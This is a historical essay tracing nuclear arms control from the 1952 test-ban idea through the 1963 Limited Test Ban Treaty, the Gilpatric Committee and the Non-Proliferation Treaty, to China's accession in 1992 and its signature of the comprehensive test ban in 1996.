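When the United States was about to test its first hydrogen bomb, Bush suggested proposing to the Soviets that neither country test one. The blogger johnw explains in *An Account of the Report of the State Department's Disarmament Panel* that the explosions would be too large to hide, so the ban would not need the inspectors whom the Soviets always refused. It would therefore have avoided the conflict between openness and security that had blocked agreement in 1946.

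Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, objected that the Soviets would use the ban to catch up and then break it. He also doubted that outside monitoring would always work. Acheson and the Secretary of Defense dismissed the proposal in October, and the test went ahead on 1 November.

The panel's final report, "Armaments and American Policy", reached Acheson in January 1953, days before he left office. The panel warned that the United States and the Soviet Union would soon each have enough bombs to do the other terrible damage, whichever had more. This would create a "strange stability" in which statesmen had to decide against using the weapons "not once but every time". The panel saw no immediate prospect of arms control and advised the government to withdraw from the United Nations disarmament talks. It recommended more candour with the American public, closer consultation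 with allies, better air defences and better communication with Moscow.

Eisenhower heard Oppenheimer summarise these ideas at a talk in New York in February 1953, and asked the National Security Council to study the report. The report's call for candour appealed to him most. This led to a plan for a public information campaign, and then to his Atoms for Peace speech that December, in which he proposed international cooperation on civilian nuclear energy. The Council also adopted a policy on sharing atomic information with allies. Its text, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, National Security Affairs*, cites two memoranda on "Armaments and American Policy". The panel had wanted candour to prepare the way for arms control, but Eisenhower mostly treated it as an end in itself and did not take up the test ban.

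### Fallout and the price of refusing

Eisenhower had built his defence policy on nuclear weapons, partly because they cost less than large conventional forces. He made Lewis Strauss chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed and tested the weapons. Strauss told him that continued testing kept the United States ahead, and senior Pentagon officials agreed. Until early 1959, American negotiators also insisted on linking a test ban to progress on disarmament in general, a condition that the physicist Hans Bethe and others thought unworkable.

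At the end of February 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Bravo in the Pacific. Its designers had expected at most eight megatons, but it yielded fifteen, about a thousand times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and probably contributed to the death of one of them. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford 2003), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, includes a military analysis from that May. According to the analysis, a bomb of this size could spread life-threatening fallout over about 5,000 square miles.

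The Atomic Energy Commission denied that its tests harmed anyone's health, though its own studies raised doubts, especially about radioactive strontium in food. Strauss told the National Security Council in 1955 that he had cut the passages on genetics from a planned public statement on fallout because so little was known about the subject (U.S. State Department, *Memorandum of Discussion at the 236th Meeting of the National Security Council*, 1955). That may have been honest caution, but it also kept an alarming question out of the statement. A government study in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths from cancer in the United States.

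Protest spread around the world, and Adlai Stevenson, Eisenhower's Democratic opponent in the 1956 election, came out strongly for a test ban. Eisenhower had already seen the political problem in May 1954, when he told the National Security Council that a moratorium could put the Russians "on the spot" and complained that "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." Within three months of Bravo he was considering a halt, though his remarks concerned the country's reputation rather than the danger of fallout. He was not ready to overrule Strauss, so the policy did not change.

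In April 1958 Eisenhower's Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, asked a group of advisers whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". He feared losing Japan, West Germany and Britain as allies. The Soviet government had announced a few weeks earlier that it was stopping its own tests, which made every further American test look worse.

### Scientists for and against

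Strauss had strong scientific support. In June 1957 he brought the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Edward Teller to the White House to tell Eisenhower that a few more years of testing would produce "clean" bombs with very little fallout. If they were right, a test ban would hinder efforts to make nuclear weapons less harmful. Burr and Montford note that the idea led to no significant results, and that early tests of "clean" devices produced much more fallout than the Hiroshima bomb.

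Eisenhower began to hear other views that October, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and the political shock raised the standing of scientists in Washington. Isidor Rabi, a physicist who led an existing group of government science advisers, urged him to stop testing while the United States was ahead. Eisenhower then appointed James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his science adviser and created the President's Science Advisory Committee. He did this in response to Sputnik, and there is no sign that he chose these people for their views on testing. Their influence on him is therefore better evidence that advice can change a leader's mind than it would be if he had chosen them to support a view he already held.

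Bethe, who sat on the new committee, led a working group on whether the country could safely stop testing. It reported in March 1958 that by the end of the year the United States should be ahead of the Soviet Union in nearly all weight classes of weapon. It also thought that monitoring stations, on-site inspections and overflights could together verify a ban. The Soviets might be able to hide very small tests, but they could not improve their weapons much without a serious risk of detection. The group admitted that underground tests would be the hardest to detect.

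These findings weakened both of Strauss's main arguments, since a ban would now preserve an American lead and the Soviets would have trouble cheating. On 20 August 1958 Strauss, who had left the commission, met Eisenhower to argue against a moratorium. Eisenhower answered that the commission's position "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future". Two days later he announced that the United States would stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. He agreed to share information on weapons design with Britain to get it to join.

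Eisenhower had already expressed a wish to stop testing in 1954, and the scientists later gave him grounds for rejecting the advice of the people who ran the weapons programme. His motives were still mixed. At a meeting in January 1959, he and his aides discussed the "propaganda mileage" in a moratorium and doubted that the Soviets would ever accept a true agreement.

### The Geneva experts and the problem of underground tests

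Before he announced the moratorium, Eisenhower had agreed with the British Prime Minister, Harold Macmillan, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to let scientists consider whether anyone could monitor a ban. Their experts met in Geneva in the summer of 1958. They concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They left open who would staff the posts and who would decide when a suspicious event called for an inspection.

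A nuclear test in the atmosphere is hard to hide. Aircraft can collect the radioactive debris, and instruments can detect the pressure wave and the electromagnetic pulse. When a test is underground, the rock traps most of the debris, and distant instruments record little except a tremor. Earthquakes cause tremors too, so if analysts can't tell whether a tremor came from a test or an earthquake, someone has to inspect the site.

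Within months, Air Force analysts disputed the experts' conclusions. They studied American underground tests from that autumn and decided that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. They also raised their estimate of how many earthquakes matched a small explosion in strength. If they were right, a reliable ban would need many more inspections. The Soviets refused to discuss the new data, and Dulles worried that they would see "a breach of faith". The Soviets were right to challenge the figures, because the analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. The analysts' work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years.

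Teller and other opponents of a ban also argued that a country could disguise an underground test by a method called decoupling. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes the rock around it and sends out a strong tremor. If it goes off in the middle of a very large cavity, the pressure has spread out by the time it reaches the walls, and much less of the energy enters the ground as a seismic wave. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, worked out the theory. In principle, a cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of 200, so a 100-kiloton test would look like one of half a kiloton.

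The practical difficulty was the size of the hole, since a test of only ten kilotons would need about a million cubic metres of empty space, a sphere roughly 125 metres across. A panel of scientists led by Robert Bacher doubted that anyone would build one, but found that Latter's theory survived "severe theoretical scrutiny", and Bethe confirmed it. In July 1959 George Kistiakowsky, who had replaced Killian as science adviser, briefed Eisenhower using the mistaken earthquake figures. He said inspectors would have to visit about 1,715 sites in the Soviet Union every year to be sure of catching very small tests. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

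His officials disagreed about how certain they needed to be of detecting violations. Conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted a system that would catch every one. Christian Herter, who succeeded Dulles, reported that Eisenhower wanted only "a reasonable level of deterrence". That might be enough. If inspectors visited one in five unexplained tremors, chosen at random, a government that secretly held five tests would run about a two-thirds risk of a visit to at least one of them. But Harold Brown, a weapons scientist who advised the American negotiators, objected that inspectors who reached the right area would probably still find nothing.

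In February 1960 the United States proposed banning all tests except underground explosions below about 20 kilotons, the level above which it trusted its instruments to detect a test. The Soviets accepted on condition that all three countries also suspend the smaller tests while their scientists did joint research on detection. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission advised against this. Eisenhower overruled them and agreed to a one-year suspension, saying that he "could not stand out against some kind of reasonable solution". Only the number of inspections and the length of the suspension remained to be settled at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the summit collapsed.

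### Kennedy and the number of inspections

Kennedy took office in 1961 wanting a treaty, mainly to discourage other countries, above all China, from building nuclear weapons. He also faced strong pressure to resume testing. A panel led by the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky told him that there was no urgent technical need to test, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, rejected its report. By early August Kennedy was telling the National Security Council that the United States should "clearly resume testing fairly soon". He was worried mostly about opinion at the United Nations.

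Khrushchev broke the moratorium on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin, before Kennedy had decided whether to end it himself. Two days later Kennedy and Macmillan proposed a ban on atmospheric tests that each country would monitor with its own instruments. Khrushchev refused, and Kennedy resumed underground testing that month and atmospheric testing in April 1962. The Soviet tests included a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest that any country has exploded.

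Meanwhile, the two sides had reduced the problem of verification to how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious tremors on Soviet territory.

| | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | About 20 | 3 |
| 1961 | 12 to 20 | None, by the end of the year |
| Early 1963 | 8 to 10, with 5 as Kennedy's private limit | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Inspection in principle, with no number at first | None |

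By July 1962, American scientists in a research programme called Vela had found that the Soviet Union had fewer small earthquakes than Air Force analysts had believed, which made it harder to defend demands for a high number of inspections. The Soviets said this proved that inspections were unnecessary. Kennedy's advisers thought inspections were still needed to deter cheating, but they could now settle for fewer.

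Khrushchev did not want more than a few inspectors. He wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", and the JFK Library also cites the Soviet Union's exaggeration of the size of its missile force. In March 1963 he told the British ambassador that the West wanted to bring in spies. He had some reason to think so, because Eisenhower and his officials had valued inspection partly for putting "qualified observers" inside a closed country. The KGB had also recently caught Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who had been passing military secrets to Britain and the United States.

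### From Cuba to Moscow

In October 1962 American spy planes found that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy blockaded the island, and for several days the two countries were close to war before Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. At the end of the year Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting two or three inspections. He claimed that Arthur Dean, an American negotiator, had told a Soviet diplomat that this would be enough. Dean denied it and his interpreter supported him, but no American record of the conversation exists. Talks broke down in January 1963 because Kennedy had authorised his negotiator to go down only to five inspections and the Soviets would not go above three.

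Norman Cousins, an American editor and campaigner against nuclear testing, had been meeting Khrushchev secretly since 1962 to try to resolve this dispute. Kennedy, Macmillan and Khrushchev were also writing to one another confidentially, bypassing their official negotiators. By early June they had agreed to hold high-level talks in Moscow.

Kennedy announced the talks in a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963. He called for an easing of the Cold War and promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries refrained. Burr and Montford consider Cousins an important influence on the speech and trace its phrase about making the world safe for diversity to him. This is good evidence that he affected how Kennedy presented the policy, but much weaker evidence that he affected the terms of the treaty, since his efforts had concerned the number of inspections and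 the final treaty provided for none. Khrushchev called the speech the "best speech by any president since Roosevelt", and his government let the Soviet press print it in full.

On 2 July, in East Berlin, Khrushchev proposed a ban covering only the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans. Kennedy sent Averell Harriman, a former ambassador to Moscow, with wide discretion to reach an agreement. When Harriman and the British envoy, Lord Hailsham, met Khrushchev on 15 July, they first raised a complete ban, and Khrushchev withdrew every concession he had made on inspection. They then turned to the limited treaty. Harriman put off a Soviet request for a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. The White House needed a withdrawal clause to win over the Senate, and Harriman secured one that let a country leave if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject endangered its supreme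 interests. The negotiators finished on 25 July.

They could finish so quickly because a treaty that left out underground tests needed no inspectors, so neither side had to give way on the principle of inspection. Each government could watch for the other kinds of test from outside the other's territory, with its own instruments. The Americans already knew that this worked. When the Soviets resumed testing in September 1961, American acoustic sensors identified the first explosion almost immediately, before data arrived from any other instrument, and analysts roughly estimated its size. Bush had seen the same advantage in 1952, when he proposed banning only the tests that nobody could hide.

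The eventual compromise, a limited ban, was also an older idea, and one of its sources was an official who wanted to protect the weapons programme. In January 1959 John McCone, who had replaced Strauss at the Atomic Energy Commission, urged Dulles to offer a ban on atmospheric tests alone so that underground testing could continue. Dulles rejected this as politically impossible, but Eisenhower made a similar offer that April and Khrushchev turned it down.

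### How much the missile crisis explains

The JFK Library presents the Cuban missile crisis as a turning point, after which Kennedy and Khrushchev saw how close they had come to nuclear war and reopened their dialogue on testing. Burr and Montford agree that the crisis increased interest in a treaty on both sides. But it did not create that interest, because both sides had already proposed bans. The Soviets had called for one since the mid-1950s, and in August 1962, two months before the crisis, the United States and Britain offered both a complete ban and a limited one, though Khrushchev rejected them.

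Khrushchev's first concession after the Cuban missile crisis was to accept two or three inspections, which returned him to roughly his 1960 position. He kept rejecting a limited treaty until the late spring of 1963, more than six months after the missiles left Cuba. If fear of war had been enough to change his mind about a limited treaty, we would expect him to have accepted one sooner.

The Berlin crisis of 1961 was also a serious confrontation between Kennedy and Khrushchev, but it made both governments more interested in testing. A dangerous crisis can push leaders towards an arms race as well as towards a treaty. By 1963, though, both countries had finished large series of tests, so they had less to lose by stopping than they would have had in 1961.

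China probably affected Khrushchev's timing as much as Cuba did. His quarrel with Mao Zedong's government was becoming public that summer, and China was preparing to test a bomb. Harriman believed that Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate the Chinese, and the wife of the Soviet Foreign Minister told the American ambassador much the same at a reception. The CIA also listed slowing the spread of nuclear weapons as a possible motive, along with easing tension in Europe so that Khrushchev could cut defence spending. These American interpretations may be wrong, but they fit the dates better than Cuba alone does.

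Kennedy's reasons were much the same before and after the Cuban missile crisis. In July 1962 his Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, advised him that a complete ban would probably favour the United States, which was ahead in weapons design, and that an atmospheric ban would let it test underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. Kennedy used the same reasoning a year later, when he told the chairman of the Joint Chiefs that a limited ban "is to the advantage of the U.S." Fear of war probably made Kennedy and Khrushchev more willing to settle for a partial treaty in 1963, and it gave Kennedy an audience for his speech, but it explains much less about what the treaty contained.

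### The Joint Chiefs and the Senate

In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs argued that the United States could keep its superiority only through "an energetic test program in all environments". The treaty needed the support of two thirds of the senators voting, and Kennedy would almost certainly have lost if the Chiefs had testified against it. He sent Harriman to Moscow without waiting for the Chiefs to agree, but his administration had been preparing an offer to them since February, which included plans to keep the weapons laboratories strong and test sites ready.

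On 12 August, a week after the signing, the Chiefs endorsed the treaty on condition that the government adopt four safeguards: an "aggressive" programme of underground tests, well-supported weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric testing, and better monitoring of other countries' nuclear activities. They thought the treaty would widen the split between Moscow and Beijing, but feared that public "euphoria" would make the United States less vigilant. Carl Kaysen, one of Kennedy's aides, later described their conditions as a "high price". The safeguards were an early case of a ratification premium, the spending or other concession a leader offers to win support for a treaty at home. The programme to stay ready for atmospheric testing alone lasted until 1993 and cost between 1.6 and 3 billion dollars.

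Teller testified against the treaty, but Kennedy courted doubtful Republicans and the public strongly supported it. On 24 September 1963 the Senate consented to ratification by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than the two-thirds majority required.

### What stopped and what went on

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union never tested in the atmosphere again. More than a hundred other countries signed the treaty, but France and China refused. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and conducted 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980, while France conducted 50 in the South Pacific. Kennedy had offered France help that might have made such tests unnecessary, but President Charles de Gaulle would not accept conditions on how France could use its weapons.

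The treaty therefore did a great deal for public health but little to slow the arms race. EBSCO's *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty* notes that underground testing increased. The first safeguard had committed the United States to a large programme of such tests. Designers could still develop new warheads, though at greater expense. Some of Kennedy's advisers had recognised that a country without nuclear weapons could build one by testing underground, but they thought the treaty was worth trying anyway.

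The signatories had said in the treaty that they would keep working towards an end to all tests. When other countries called a conference in January 1991 to extend the ban underground, the United States said it would block any amendment, according to the State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. Governments negotiated a separate treaty banning all tests in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it three years later.

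## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: how Johnson came to seek it and China to join it

Kennedy had hoped that the test ban would discourage other countries from building nuclear weapons, but it did not prohibit them from doing so. In 1968 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened for signature the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which addressed that problem directly. It recognised five nuclear powers, and nearly every other country has since promised not to become one. Lyndon Johnson, who became President after Kennedy's assassination in November 1963, gave the idea little priority for more than two years before he pursued it seriously. China, one of the five, did not join until 1992.

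### A shared fleet or a treaty

In March 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might be able to make nuclear weapons by the 1970s. In an essay for *Asterisk*, Carl Robichaud traces the forecast to a secret study by McNamara, who expected eight more states to gain that ability within ten years, including China, India, Japan, Israel and West Germany. The UN General Assembly had already called for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons in the Irish Resolution of 1961, which both superpowers supported.

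The main obstacle was West Germany. American officials feared that a rich country on the front line of the Cold War, whose British and French allies had nuclear weapons, would eventually want its own. Since 1960 the United States had therefore been discussing a multilateral force with its NATO allies. This would be a fleet armed with American nuclear missiles. Several allies would own and crew the fleet jointly, but Washington would keep a veto over firing the missiles. In late 1964 Britain proposed a variation called the Atlantic Nuclear Force, which would also include British nuclear weapons.

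The State Department saw the shared force as a way to prevent proliferation, because it would give the West Germans a part in nuclear defence without a bomb of their own. The Soviet government thought it would give West Germany a way to get a bomb, and would not accept a treaty that allowed the force. Johnson's government therefore had to choose between the two, and at first it preferred the force. That was defensible, because a treaty with Moscow would be worth little if it drove West Germany to build a bomb, and nobody could be sure that the Soviets would sign even if Washington gave up the force.

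Officials had warnings about other countries. The State Department's *Draft Position Paper*, written in 1964 while China was still preparing its first test, estimated that at least three or four more states could already decide to make nuclear weapons and be confident of succeeding, and predicted that the number would rise as nuclear power stations spread.

### China's test and the outside committee

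China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964, as the Americans had expected. A record of a meeting on 15 September, published by the National Security Archive, indicates that Johnson's senior advisers had provisionally ruled out a pre-emptive strike.

The test showed that a poor country could build a bomb and put pressure on China's neighbours. India had lost a border war to China two years earlier. Some American officials began to ask whether a friendly Asian country with nuclear weapons might be useful. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, wondered at a meeting that November whether the United States should always oppose an Indian or Japanese bomb.

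William Foster wanted to move towards an agreement. He directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which Congress had created in 1961. On 23 November, according to ACDA's administrative history, he sent the government's senior arms control officials an outline of subjects to discuss with the new Soviet leaders, who had removed Khrushchev two days before the Chinese test.

Johnson turned to a committee of outsiders. Its chairman, Roswell Gilpatric, had been McNamara's deputy at the Pentagon until earlier that year. Several members had worked on the earlier attempts at arms control. McCloy had helped to oversee the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, Allen Dulles had sat on the disarmament panel of 1952, Kistiakowsky had advised Eisenhower on the test ban, and Arthur Dean had negotiated over it for Kennedy. The committee also included General Alfred Gruenther, who had commanded NATO's forces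 in Europe. Because the members were not doves, Johnson could expect people who distrusted arms control to take their advice seriously.

A draft programme for the committee, also in the National Security Archive, suggested stirring up opposition to Chinese testing, dissuading individual countries from starting weapons programmes, slowing the spread of technical knowledge and building support at the United Nations for an agreement. The members soon found that American policies conflicted. *Pages 149-153 from Roswell Gilpatric Personal Papers 9-34-c-4-4-3* (2023) summarises a meeting at which they tried to reconcile them, or at least understand the consequences of not doing so. The policies included the multilateral force, military aid and Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology.

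### What the committee recommended

The Committee on Nuclear Proliferation presented its report to Johnson on 21 January 1965. Its members wrote that they had disagreed at first but now unanimously believed that preventing the further spread of nuclear weapons, to friendly countries as well as hostile ones, served the national interest. They conceded that an Indian or Japanese bomb might look like a useful counterweight to China's, but they did not believe the spread would stop there. Pakistan, Israel and Egypt would probably follow, and it would then be unrealistic to expect West Germany to abstain. They thought this chain of decisions could begin within months.

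They feared nuclear war, but they also argued that the spread of nuclear weapons would hurt American interests. As more countries acquired bombs, the United States would lose diplomatic and military influence, and Americans would want to withdraw from the world to avoid being drawn into a nuclear conflict. Withdrawal would not protect them, because even a small new arsenal might eventually threaten millions of American lives.

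The committee's first recommendation was to seek the widest possible treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and to put strong pressure on countries such as West Germany, India, Israel and Sweden to join. It also wanted a complete test ban, nuclear-free zones in Latin America and Africa, and international safeguards on all civilian nuclear trade.

The committee expected a treaty to work only if individual countries had reasons to obey it. The United States might promise to respond to a nuclear attack on India, provided India built no nuclear weapons. It could also help India gain prestige through civilian science and a larger role at the United Nations, and let Indian officials know that it would reconsider its aid if they built a bomb. Israel would lose American assurances against an Egyptian invasion if it acquired nuclear weapons. The committee also asked for economic sanctions that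 the government could quickly impose on any country that decided to build them.

The members also doubted that other countries would forgo nuclear weapons for ever while the superpowers kept adding to their arsenals. They suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze their numbers of missiles and bombers and then cut them by perhaps 30 per cent. A quicker step would be an 18-to-24-month halt in building launchers for long-range and defensive missiles, with compliance checked by national technical means.

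The members could not agree about the shared NATO force. Some thought that West Germany might build its own bomb without it. Others thought it would be enough to consult the West Germans more closely on nuclear planning, and to warn them that American troops would leave if they built a bomb. A third group wanted to emphasise German reunification, which neither the Soviets nor the French would allow if Germany had nuclear weapons. But they all agreed that Washington should start seeking a treaty without waiting to settle the matter.

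### Why Johnson shelved the report and then followed it

McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned Johnson on the day of the meeting that Rusk had "real doubts" about the recommendations. The State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes his advice that Johnson "reserve" his position and allow no public discussion for the time being. In *Statement by the President to the Members of the Committee*, Johnson (1965) thanked the members for their "patient and searching counsel" without endorsing any of it. He forbade officials to show the report to anyone outside a small circle without his approval. The committee had drafted a 13-page presidential directive to carry out its programme, but the White House never issued it.

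Endorsing the report would have meant overruling Secretary of State Rusk and alarming the West German government, which faced an election in September 1965. Rusk discussed the report with the West German ambassador on 9 July, according to the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation between Secretary of State Rusk* (1965).

In June 1965 Robert Kennedy, the late president's brother and now a senator, called for a treaty in his first major Senate speech. Johnson regarded him as a rival, so the speech may have made the President less willing to act at once, even as it made the subject harder to ignore. Foster argued publicly that summer that a treaty would be worth some strain in NATO. In May 1966 the Senate voted 84 to 0 for a resolution supporting efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Johnson could now expect the Senate to approve a treaty, which John Kennedy could not assume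 when he sent Harriman to Moscow.

Meanwhile, support for the shared force had weakened. France opposed it, Britain had little enthusiasm for it, and Congress did not want to pay for it. Johnson had told officials in December 1964 not to press the allies to accept it. McNamara then offered them a cheaper substitute, a committee in which West Germany and others could discuss nuclear planning with the United States. In July 1966 Johnson announced that his government would look for treaty language acceptable to both sides.

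The historian Francis Gavin argues that the committee's recommendations helped transform American policy and prepare the way for the treaty. Arms Control Wonk's *The Gilpatric Committee Report* (2009) nominates the report as the most important American arms control document to have received so little notice. The main direction of policy in 1966 matched the report, including the closer consultation that some members had preferred to a shared fleet. But McNamara, Foster and many senators were pressing for much the same things, so the match alone doesn't show that the committee persuaded Johnson. The committee probably did more to discredit the idea of letting friendly countries have bombs than to get Johnson to act, since he waited until the shared force had nearly collapsed and the Senate had voted.

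China's test does not explain the timing on its own either. It led Johnson to ask for advice, but he set that advice aside and began serious bargaining only about twenty months after the test. By then a treaty was easier to accept because he no longer had to give up a NATO force that the allies wanted. He does not seem to have changed his mind about the danger.

### The bargain over West Germany

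In August 1965 the United States proposed a draft treaty that would have allowed a shared NATO nuclear force, as long as no additional state or organisation gained independent power to use nuclear weapons. A month later, a Soviet draft forbade nuclear states from giving other countries any access to the weapons through an alliance. Read strictly, it threatened NATO's existing arrangements, under which West German aircraft and missiles could carry American warheads that American troops guarded in peacetime.

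Rusk and Gromyko, who was by then the Soviet Foreign Minister, worked out the compromise in the autumn of 1966. Nuclear states would promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever", including an alliance. This ruled out a jointly owned fleet. But the text did not mention consultation, planning or American weapons on allied territory. Washington told its allies that whatever the treaty did not forbid was still allowed, and the Soviet government did not publicly challenge this reading.

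Each side got what it cared about most. The Soviets got a legal barrier to a West German bomb, and the Americans kept their weapons in West Germany and their consultations with its government. Both superpowers stood to gain from this agreement about a third country, though some analysts think they could bargain this way only because each could by then destroy the other. Rusk had been the chief sceptic in Johnson's cabinet, yet he negotiated the central clause himself. He could do so without deciding he had been wrong about West Germany, because McNamara's committee now offered the West German government another way to take part.

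### What each side promised

The superpowers presented identical drafts in August 1967 but left the article on inspections blank. According to ACDA's history, the negotiators spent the rest of the year on amendments, safeguards and security assurances. Countries without nuclear weapons wanted something in return for agreeing not to acquire them, and they got several additions to the text.

In the final treaty, the states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 agreed not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries to make them. Five states met that definition, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other parties agreed not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency, a UN-linked body founded in 1957, check that they did not divert nuclear material from civilian use. In return they kept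 the right to civilian nuclear energy, and the parties able to help them with it agreed to do so. All parties agreed to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament, but the treaty set no deadline.

The exchange was unequal. Countries without nuclear weapons accepted a specific ban and inspections, while nuclear states accepted a duty to negotiate that nobody could enforce. Any party could withdraw with three months' notice, under a clause that resembled the one Harriman had obtained in Moscow. The treaty was to last 25 years, after which the parties would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

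Johnson's representatives signed the treaty on 1 July 1968. The Senate put off its vote after Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August, and approved the treaty in March 1969, under Nixon. It took effect in 1970.

Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa all stayed out and built nuclear weapons. After India exploded a device in 1974, exporters agreed on tighter controls, and the number of parties to the treaty rose from 46 to 91 by 1975. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. Robichaud attributes this to a combination of security guarantees, export controls, sanctions and a growing belief that nuclear weapons were not worth having. He also cites the historian Jonathan Hunt's finding that bargains inside alliances restrained some countries. The Gilpatric Committee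 had also expected a treaty to work only alongside such measures. The treaty did much less to restrain the superpowers, which together had 57,000 nuclear weapons when the Cold War ended.

### China outside the treaty

China had already rejected the test ban. In 1963 Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, asked Zhu Guangya, the physicist who was technical director of China's bomb programme, to assess it. *Controlled Exchanges* (Wang 2019) describes Zhu's report, "The Ban on Nuclear Tests Is a Big Scam". Zhu pointed out that the Americans and Soviets had finished nearly all the atmospheric tests they needed and could do the rest underground, while China had not yet tested a bomb. He concluded that the two powers meant to stop China from getting one. He was partly right, since Kennedy did hope for that.

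In 1968 the Chinese press called the Non-Proliferation Treaty a fraud. The two superpowers had written it together and would keep their arsenals while other countries gave up nuclear weapons. China had quarrelled with both of them, and Taiwan still held China's seat at the United Nations, which endorsed the treaty. But the treaty would barely have restricted China's weapons programme. China had tested a bomb before the treaty's cut-off date, so it could have joined as a nuclear state and kept its whole arsenal. China objected to the superpowers' monopoly on decisions, and opposing the treaty also let it speak for developing countries that resented it.

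In the early 1980s, China offered to consider joining talks on nuclear cuts once the United States and the Soviet Union had halved their arsenals. By 1988, when the superpowers were seriously discussing deep cuts, it was asking for "drastic" reductions instead, as Gill and Medeiros (2000) note in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*.

### The weapons scientists

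In 1986 the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping, under international pressure, overruled the heads of the weapons programme and decided that China would not test in the atmosphere again. China gave up little, since its last atmospheric test had been in 1980. But Wang reports that Zhu and his colleagues learned from the decision that diplomacy could suddenly change their work. They expected the United States to push next for a ban on all tests and wanted to know what was coming.

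The American physicist Wolfgang Panofsky gave them a way to find out. He had advised Eisenhower's negotiators on detecting nuclear tests in space, and was now helping China build a particle accelerator. He also chaired a US National Academy of Sciences committee that held confidential arms control talks with Soviet scientists, and he hoped to start similar talks in Beijing. On 23 May 1988 he met about thirty Chinese scientists and analysts, several of whom had designed nuclear weapons. They were so senior that he had found the guest list "somewhat frightening".

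Zhu stayed away, but T. D. Lee, a Chinese American physicist who knew both men, brought them together at lunch the next day. Zhu mentioned the "political sensitivity" of setting up a Chinese committee and promised to do his best. In October a smaller Chinese group held two days of talks with Panofsky's colleagues. Hu Side, a weapons designer, said he saw little military value in a treaty that banned only the larger underground tests. The hardest part of a hydrogen bomb to develop is the small fission bomb that sets it off, and designers could usually test that below the proposed limit. In 1991 Zhu became chairman of a permanent Chinese Scientists' Group on Arms Control.

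Political scientists would call such a group an epistemic community, a network of experts who share a view of a problem and bring that view into government. The Chinese group was less independent than the term may suggest. Zhu needed permission from the Central Military Commission, the country's highest military body, before the talks could begin. Hu later recalled that during the October meeting the participants reported every night to Zhu, who suggested which questions to ask and what opinions to express. At first the scientists were at least partly gathering information for the weapons programme.

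Wang suggests that the dialogue may have helped persuade the Chinese government to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and sign the test ban, but he has no document showing this. He also thinks Panofsky may have influenced China's decision to stop insisting on a right to "peaceful" nuclear explosions, such as those for engineering projects. This is doubtful, because China was still asking for such an exception in the test ban negotiations of the mid-1990s, years after Panofsky had argued against it.

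### Joining in 1992 and signing in 1996

China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992. Gill and Medeiros connect this with Beijing's effort to escape its diplomatic isolation after the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. France, the only other nuclear power recognized by the treaty that had not joined, announced in June 1991 that it would do so, and China announced its decision two months later. China gave up very little by joining, so its accession is better evidence of its diplomatic position than of its view of nuclear weapons.

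The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, was a much more serious commitment. Gill and Medeiros call it the first multilateral agreement in which China accepted a verifiable cap on its weapons capabilities. When negotiations began in January 1994, the other four recognised nuclear states had stopped testing. France later resumed for a few months, and after it finished in January 1996, China was the only country still testing.

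| Commitment | What it cost China |
|---|---|
| 1986: no more atmospheric tests | Little, since the last one had been in 1980 |
| 1992: Non-Proliferation Treaty | No weapons or tests, but a duty not to help others get the bomb |
| 1996: signature of the comprehensive test ban | All further nuclear tests |
| 1997: private assurance to the United States on Iran | New nuclear sales to Iran, including a uranium plant and two reactors |

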